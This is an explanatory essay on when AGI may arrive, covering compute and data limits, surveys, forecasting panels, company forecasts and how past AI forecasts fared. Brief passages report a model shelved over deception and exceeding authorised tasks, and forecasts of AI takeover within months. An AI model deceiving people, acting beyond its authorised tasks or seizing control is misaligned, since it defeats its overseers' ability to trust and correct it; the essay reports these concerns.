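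LeCun now argues, independently of that calculation, that language models don't understand the physical world well enough to reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta to start a company that builds world models, which are systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan. His claim about language models could be true without delaying AGI as defined here, which covers cognitive work. It is a much better argument against early dates for robots that can do any manual job.

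François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. In 2024 he argued that making language models bigger would not solve ARC. He was probably right about size alone, but companies also added reasoning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to pass by memorising answers because it puts the player into unfamiliar games without explaining the rules.

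MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, points out that Astra used software that preserved its reasoning between moves, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison did not. That difference makes the improvement look bigger, but 99.9% is still a good score. The ARC Prize team calls the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but says that passing the test does not prove general intelligence. AI's earlier failure on ARC was good evidence that it lacked something important, and passing the test removes only that piece of evidence.

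Deep learning has kept progressing since 2022, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that it was hitting a wall. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Latent Space. But some tests for AGI that Marcus proposed the same year have held up better than that claim. One was to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and another was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. By July 2026, the best model had scored 56% on a test by METR and Epoch AI that involves rebuilding whole programs, some of them tens of thousands of lines long.

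Marcus has long held that neural networks are unreliable without explicit symbolic reasoning, the kind that ordinary programs do. AI agents now routinely write and run such programs. This may not be the combination Marcus had in mind, but companies don't have to invent it, so the need for symbolic reasoning is a weak reason to expect a delay.

Many researchers once shared these doubts. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because its question was about a method rather than a date, and the methods have changed a good deal since then.

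Some people now share this doubt while accepting nearly everything that AI companies report about engineering. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman within a few years at running large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models very different in nature. On the panel, O'Neill raised the related possibility that further progress will need a fundamentally new technique that today's AI won't be able to invent. His example was the first GPT model. DeepMind had been trying to reach intelligence through games, and nobody could have learned from the scores in those games to try predicting the next word of a large body of text instead.

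Kokotajlo answers that faster research will also find new methods sooner. That argument works if finding them mostly requires trying many ideas, but less well if someone must first recognize that the field is pursuing the wrong goal. Nobody has directly tested whether AI can do that, and the results on open-ended research give some reason to doubt it. Those results are weak evidence for any particular date, though, because people could still supply the occasional new goal while AI does the rest.

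### Money, chips, electricity and data

Progress has also depended on inputs that can't keep growing this fast forever. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Their plans for 2026, listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. Two more years of growth at that rate would bring the total to about $2.4 trillion in 2028.

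Investors are already nervous. Chip stocks lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed the sell-off on 5 November to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political obstacles to data centres. The building boom has also pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026).

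Five large companies have already committed to the $3 trillion in that title, which is a reason not to expect a sudden stop. But some of the commitments are leases of up to 30 years, and some have nothing to do with AI, so the figure overstates how much they will soon spend on chips.

Even if spending stopped growing, the total number of chips would keep rising for a while. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions had always grown at that rate, the world's total capacity would equal about 13 months of additions at the current pace. If additions now stayed flat and no chips wore out, total capacity would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

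Electricity could limit growth even if funding continues. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) reports that on 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states. Developers can build elsewhere, so the votes are more likely to delay construction and raise its cost than to stop it. Before the current boom, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla and colleagues, 2024) estimated that power and chip supplies would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, so the estimate leaves a lot of room for growth this decade.

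The effect of slower growth on AGI dates depends on how far away AGI already is. Suppose that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. If training compute instead grew 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold:

new wait / old wait = ln 9 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.46

| Wait if training compute triples every year | Wait if it grows 1.5-fold a year | Wait if it stops growing |
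|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 4.4 years | 6 years |
| 10 years | 14.6 years | 20 years |

The delays would be longer if a shortage of chips for experiments also slowed the search for better algorithms, and shorter if AI were making algorithms improve much faster. If efficiency improved three times as fast as in the example, stopping compute growth completely would lengthen the wait by only a third. Limited inputs are therefore a weak objection to a forecast of 2027, especially since the data centres for 2027 are mostly built or under construction. They matter much more to someone who thinks AGI probably won't arrive in the 2020s and is estimating how likely it is in the early 2030s.

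Training data is another limit. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers have responded by using AI to generate more of the training material. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said on the panel that large amounts of synthetic reasoning data take a model about 80% of the way to its final level before the main reinforcement learning begins. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is too complex for any simulator to capture.

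So far the results favour Millidge in mathematics and coding, where a program can check synthetic answers and discard the bad ones. Sutton and Javed have a stronger case in work where answers are hard to check. A data shortage would then hold AI back in the same kinds of work as its poor judgement does, so the two should not count as separate reasons for delay.

### Deliberate slowdown

AI could also arrive later because people decide to slow it down. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI has since written that stricter safety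 requirements are slowing its releases.

A later release does not necessarily mean later AGI, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research. It would be unwise, though, to give much independence to a model that deceives its users. Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training its next model until at least January is more relevant, because it delays the model itself.

Several people and groups want the law to go further than Amodei's proposed speed limits, or at least to make such limits easier to agree on. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five AI developers under California's laws against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, November 2026). If the court granted their request, it would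 greatly delay AGI, but the suit is at an early stage.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to propose an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. It would not limit training, so it would slow development mainly through the time its checks took. Diplomacy is also slow compared with the shortest forecasts, some of which put SAR in 2027. Erdil and Kokotajlo forecast different dates, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be necessary.

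How much a pause would delay AGI depends on what it stops. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for a year but let companies keep buying chips and improving their algorithms. When the ban ended, a company could go straight to a training run nearly as large and efficient as the one it would have attempted without the ban. The ban would delay AGI by up to a year if AGI had been due during that time, but might hardly delay it if it had been due several years later. A ban on using AI for AI research would remove the extra labour that the shortest forecasts assume, and could delay AGI for longer even if every data centre stayed open.

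## What surveys, forecasting panels and company leaders predict

Respondents to two of the best-known expert surveys gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by around 2050, while Anthropic expected something similar by early 2027. The surveys' questions and timing explain part of the gap.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at the top AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Together they gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and they gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

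An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. The two dates should therefore be about the same, but the one for occupations was 69 years later. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so the two groups probably held similar views and the gap probably came from the wording.

Nobody knows exactly why the wording had this effect. One plausible cause is that the occupations version began with particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then had respondents name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

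The averaging probably widened the gap. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves. Suppose a share q of respondents see almost no chance of the event this century. The average reaches 50% only when everyone else's average chance reaches p:

p = 0.5 / (1 − q)

If 20% of respondents are that sceptical, the others' average probability has to reach 62.5%; if 40% are, it has to reach 83%, which could take decades longer. Sceptics have much less effect on the 10% dates, which were only ten years apart. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgement.

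A date like 2116 also looks more precise than the answers behind it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first survey, reports median answers for full automation of labour of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. People who answer in such round numbers may mean little more than "a very long time". AI Impacts gives some respondents a probability and asks for the year, and gives others a year and asks for the probability. The second format tends to produce later dates.

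Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, although AI Impacts had taken steps to limit this kind of bias. The objection is strongest for the questions about danger. But if researchers who find the idea of AGI silly also ignored the survey, its predicted dates are too early.

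AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle includes "sooner than we thought", so the researchers had apparently predicted earlier dates again. Their answers were 21 months old on publication and predated OpenAI's release of GPT-5 by eight months.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly to track how their forecasts change. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

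That survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

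The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

| Year | Experts' chance, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On this reckoning, the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. That is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.

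The definition explains some of the wait for LEAP's AGI. A single occupation that AI couldn't do would delay the date, as would an AI that could do everything but at ten times the cost of a person. The panel also has to notice that the definition has been met and agree that it has. But the definition can't explain the whole wait, because a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would meet nearly all of the ability requirement. Someone who expects TED-AI in 2028 should expect LEAP's AGI soon afterwards, unless they think it would stay very expensive or the panel would be slow to accept it.

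The panel's answers about METR's time horizon suggest another reason for the late date, which is that the experts expect progress to slow after 2026. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with METR's long-run trend. But the experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, which implies a doubling about every three years.

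Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but that hardly explains a fivefold slowdown. The experts seem to have followed the trend for the near future and then relied on a feeling that eight hours was far off. The superforecasters had a milder version of the same problem, expecting 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2028, which implies a doubling time of up to 20 months. If the experts made the same mistake about AGI, 2050 is too late even by their own view of current progress.

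Panelists can also answer a different question from the one readers have in mind. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an item that asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" AI progress in 2030, though it appeared to ask for the probability of rapid progress by then. A forecaster might give rapid progress a 40% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happened and 5% if it didn't. Her mean forecast for the share would be 39%, but her median would be 5%, so her answer depends on which one she reports. The LEAP team corrected its description of the result but maintained that the problem didn't affect its main findings. The AGI item doesn't have this problem, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

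Experts also disagree a lot around the median forecast. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The panel's views have shifted slowly. In its first and eighth waves, nine months apart, LEAP asked how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. METR published its assessment of Anthropic six months after the eighth wave, so these answers don't reflect it.

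### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts. By February 2025, 1,499 people had answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and their median date was 4 April 2030. On 26 July 2026, the median was 8 November 2030. The date had moved seven months later over 17 months, so the expected wait fell from about five years to a little over four.

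To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which human judges use text, images and audio to try to tell it apart from a person. As Longterm Wiki notes, it must also show robotic ability and score well on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and APPS, a set of programming problems. The robotic test is to assemble a complicated model car. These criteria differ from AGI as defined here. An AI could do nearly all cognitive work but lack the dexterity to assemble the car, and a system that passed all four tests might be unable to do most jobs.

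The question can also resolve without anyone running the tests. According to a copy of the rules in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the prediction market Manifold, a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system could pass is enough, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. Forecasters therefore have to predict what a company will claim as well as what its AI can do.

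Manifold's market on the question gave an expected date in 2036. Part of the gap between this date and Metaculus's median arises because an expected date is an average, and the chance of very late dates pulls the average later than the median. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of a date after April 2038 and a 1.7% chance of one after 2199.

### Company leaders

Company leaders give much earlier dates. In September 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company still roughly expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts AGI two to three years away. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Since September 2026, OpenAI's leaders have described AGI as already arriving.

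Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most careful case against Anthropic's March 2027 date for powerful AI in autumn 2025. If that date were right, he reckoned, AI should by September 2026 be making research engineers about five times as fast and completing most of an AI company's engineering tasks that would take a decent engineer many months. METR's trend pointed to far weaker AI at the end of 2026, with a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 16 hours and an 80% success rate on tasks that take them three. Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on a company's own tasks than on METR's.

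He then considered how progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he expected a large speed-up only at a higher level of capability. The trend could bend upwards if longer tasks were getting easier for AI to reach, but this would have to take almost full effect within the next two doublings. A breakthrough was also possible, but he thought those big enough to break the trend in automated software engineering came about once a decade. He had more sympathy for the cruder argument that AI could barely do software engineering by itself 18 months earlier and was now fairly good at it, so perhaps another 18 months would be enough.

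The cruder argument has held up better than the trend. METR's May measurement of Mythos Preview reached both of Greenblatt's end-of-year figures more than seven months early, and by autumn METR thought AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic considerably. But progress is also behind Anthropic's forecast. OpenAI's agents still failed about half of the research tasks that would take a person a few hours, far short of "many months". Greenblatt's 6% now looks somewhat low, but he still seems likely to be right that powerful AI won't arrive by early 2027. He also thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

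Company leaders have a motive to name early dates, but they also see unreleased models and internal data that outsiders don't. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that the heads of AI companies almost have to overhype their progress for their investors, and that outsiders' forecasts deserve more weight. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that leaders' recent forecasts had been only a little too optimistic, while most other groups had underestimated progress.

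Some of the leaders' statements could also hurt their own companies, which makes them less likely to be just advertising. A false claim about AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's stock market filing could bring legal trouble, and the speed limits Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic.

The people who work at Anthropic seem to believe in fast progress as well. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the company's staff with American adults:

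| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of adults who use AI at work |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job | Over half | 5% of workers |

This is decent evidence that leaders aren't just making up their optimism for investors, but weaker evidence that they are right, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join Anthropic and many of the staff do the kind of work that AI is best at. The staff's answers also fit badly with the company's official date. Powerful AI would automate nearly all AI research, yet a large minority of staff don't expect AI to be able to do even 80% of their work by 2030. It seems reasonable to trust leaders about what their models can do now, but to add a year or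 more to their dates for AGI.

### The changes of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic also changed the minds of some people outside the companies. Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it in 2030 or earlier. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, gave three days of talks that month. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the talks and a related podcast, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until safety and security are much better.

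Christiano was giving the time within which a takeover could happen, which may be much earlier than the date by which he thinks it has a 50% chance. A takeover is also a different event from AGI, so his statement should not be listed as an AGI forecast of 2027. Mowshowitz separates several such events, including the point after which human decisions no longer matter, which could come well before AI is visibly in charge. Mowshowitz's own forecast is easier to compare with others. He would be surprised but not shocked if, with no deliberate slowdown, nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) existed by the end of 2028.

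These changes of mind are not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates in response to the same assessment, Christiano and Patel discussed the subject with each other, and METR's most important data remain secret. If the assessment is wrong, many of the new forecasts will be wrong too.

*AI predictions for 2027* (2026), published in the autumn by State of AI Report, a yearly review of the AI industry, lists nine predictions. One reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't define AGI or include a test for it, so whoever grades the prediction next year will have to choose a definition afterwards. Under OpenAI's definition, they might already count it as correct. A much more useful prediction is that an autonomous team of AIs will set its own research agenda and beat human-led research on new models, given equal time and compute. That would be strong evidence of a SAR. About half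 of the report's earlier predictions came true.

In the table below, a difference in belief means one that would remain if both sides answered the same question on the same day.

| Forecasts | Due to definition | Due to date | Due to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts in 2023: 2047 for every task, 2116 for every occupation | Nearly all, including question order and averaging | None | Little, because of random assignment |
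| AI Impacts, every task: 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 | None | Nearly all; ChatGPT came out between the surveys | Little |
| LEAP: 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | None | None | All three years |
| LEAP experts: 2050; Metaculus: late 2030 | Some; LEAP requires every occupation and Metaculus requires a robot | Little; the forecasts are under three months apart | Probably most |
| "Powerful AI" by early 2027: about 50% for Anthropic, 6% for Redwood Research | A little; Redwood had to interpret both Anthropic's description and its odds | Little; Clark repeated the forecast shortly before Redwood replied | Nearly all |
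| Patel on superintelligence: most of a decade away in early 2026, by 2030 in November | Little | Nearly all | None; he changed his mind |
| LEAP experts: AGI by 2050; AI Futures Project: 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | Some; LEAP adds a cost limit and a panel's agreement | Some; METR's assessment came between them | Probably most |
| State of AI Report: "AGI 2027" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

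## How past forecasts turned out

Forecasters' past accuracy might help show which of these dates to believe. Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, so most of the record is smaller predictions about AI test scores, revenue and jobs. Since 2021, most people who predicted test scores have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance is neither simply right nor simply wrong when it happens. One common way to grade her is the Brier score:

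Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives a score of 0.25.

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for 2025. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for hacking, for biological and similar weapons, and for AI acting on its own. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had been 60%, 30% and 65%, which give Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, where lower is better. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to show that these people forecast badly, because events correctly given a 30% chance still happen three times in ten.

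For questions with numerical answers, people in the same survey could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell within 87% of the intervals for the question about a coding test, 70% for a hacking test and 58% for AI companies' revenue. Across all seven numerical questions, the figure is about 77%, close to the 80% it should be. But the survey's 900 or so intervals test forecasts of only seven outcomes, so one surprise can make hundreds of people miss together.

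AGI is a single event that, by most definitions, hasn't happened yet, so people grade forecasters on their predictions about benchmarks and revenue instead. The assumption that forecasters who were right about those are more likely to be right about AGI could easily be false, because two people may expect the same test scores next year and disagree completely about what those scores would show about progress toward AGI.

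### Early predictions and the researcher surveys

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions whose dates had already passed.

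This is a good reason to distrust a date that rests on a feeling, but it doesn't show that AGI forecasts are usually too early. Any date that passes without AGI was too early, while a forecast of 2100 that is too late can't be proven wrong until AGI arrives.

Predictions about particular tasks are easier to grade. In its first survey in 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a high school history essay. Scott Alexander graded their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. The median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one of the researchers' 90% confidence ranges had failed, because AI had not yet beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds.

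AI Impacts asked the same questions in summer 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median forecasts and none came later. ChatGPT, released a few months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, their median forecast for AI beating top poker players was 2027, but an AI had done this in 2019.

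Alexander's explanation is that people choose a number of years that suits how hard a task feels, regardless of the current year. The median change in predicted dates between the surveys was three years, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had kept their old dates and the six expected if they had always said "six years from now". In 2016 the numbers of years they chose happened to be about right, so the first survey's success was probably partly luck.

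The even split in Alexander's grading also depended on when he did it. The 2016 researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 the median date was still 2037. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, so he could not yet count the 2066 date as an error of about 40 years.

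According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI progressed more slowly at games and robotics than researchers forecast in 2016, and faster at language and programming. This matters for AGI as defined here because cognitive work depends much more on language than on physical tasks.

### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy was the most influential AGI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI" with the algorithms of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. Transformative AI here means AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

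Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra used biology as a guide. The table follows the summary in Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. The three neural-network anchors assume that the AI does about as much computing per second as a human brain. They differ in how long they assume it takes to find out whether a change improved the AI.

| Anchor | Compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
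| Neural network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computing done by animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

For the second step, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to a limit. The result was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100, with a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

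Most current forecasts are much earlier. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the difference to one input. Cotra assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year, while later data put the growth at about 200% a year, a tripling. John Crox, who graded Tom Davidson's later version of the model, entered Epoch AI's measured growth rates and got a forecast of AGI in 2030.

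A rough calculation shows why that one number matters so much. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and the anchor with the most weight needs 10¹¹ times as much. The wait is:

years = log(10¹¹) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Growth assumptions | Yearly growth | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5-fold | 28 years (2048) |
| Cotra's, but efficiency triples every year | 5.6-fold | 15 years (2035) |
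| Epoch AI's measured growth rates | 10.7-fold | 11 years (2031) |

This comes close to the published dates, though it ignores the rapid rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she expected later. Correcting efficiency alone removes 13 of the 28 years.

Cotra had taken the efficiency figure mainly from a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match an early image-recognition network fell 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't practise directly on a system that doesn't exist yet. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones where the simple improvements have already been made. According to the report, Cotra had spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

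*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the method was good and one estimate was bad. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the method failed. It argues that multiplying rough guesses works if each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not if one guess has no connection to the answer. The evolution anchor looks like such a guess, since it comes mostly from the nervous systems of tiny worms. The reply adds that much recent progress came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which a model of training compute leaves out. It estimates that GPT-5 took less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations each took about 100 times as much as the one before.

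The objection about worms matters less than it seems, because removing all but the most plausible anchor hardly changes the median. The point about thinking time is stronger, because it means a corrected model could get the date right partly by accident. It is also too early to call the corrected model a success, because although a date of 2030 matches what many people now expect, they could be wrong too.

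Both sides should agree that Cotra's original forecast was overconfident, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out that the model used single values for inputs such as efficiency. If Cotra had used a range for efficiency growth, the forecast would have given a much higher chance to early dates.

### Superforecasters and mathematics tests

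Forecasting skill in other fields didn't help much with AI. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted how AI would score on two tests in June 2022. They expected 57% on MMLU, and AI got 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but AI got 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower than theirs.

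Steinhardt forecast the scores again a year later and did well. The July 2023 MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both near the middle. Researchers can apparently learn from a surprise, at least when they forecast the same test again.

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a larger contest, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They discussed risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025 the institute could grade 38 of their short-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the scores that AI systems went on to achieve, including on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts.

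| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the tests were independent, multiplying each column would give the probability each group assigned to all three results together. That is 2.3% for the experts and 0.13% for the superforecasters, so the experts' forecasts would fit the results about 17 times better. The true ratio is smaller because a model that is good at one test is usually good at the others. But the superforecasters did worse on all three. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters must have done better on some of the others.

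Both groups also thought that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate and expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025. Some participants may have found exponential growth in spending hard to believe, a mistake many people also make with test scores.

Alexander cites a broader analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula, based on how often similar events had happened before, by 1.25 points across all questions but by only 0.88 on AI questions. AI may be unusually hard to predict, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

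### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They made their forecasts around the start of 2025, some before and some after the arrival of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that scored far above its predecessors on some tests.

| Question | Latest figure when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
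|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

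These forecasts were good, except those for Cybench and revenue. But the FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. People who answered before o3 came out forecast values about 30% too low, and people who answered afterwards forecast values about 10% too high, so the combined median fell in between. On Cybench, many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest their models were dangerous.

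Todd (2026) graded forecasts over a longer period, including his own. In August 2025, as a member of the LEAP panel, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

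Todd did better on METR's 80% time horizon. Most of the panel expected it to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd forecast six hours, which AI seems on course to reach. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two were much too slow.

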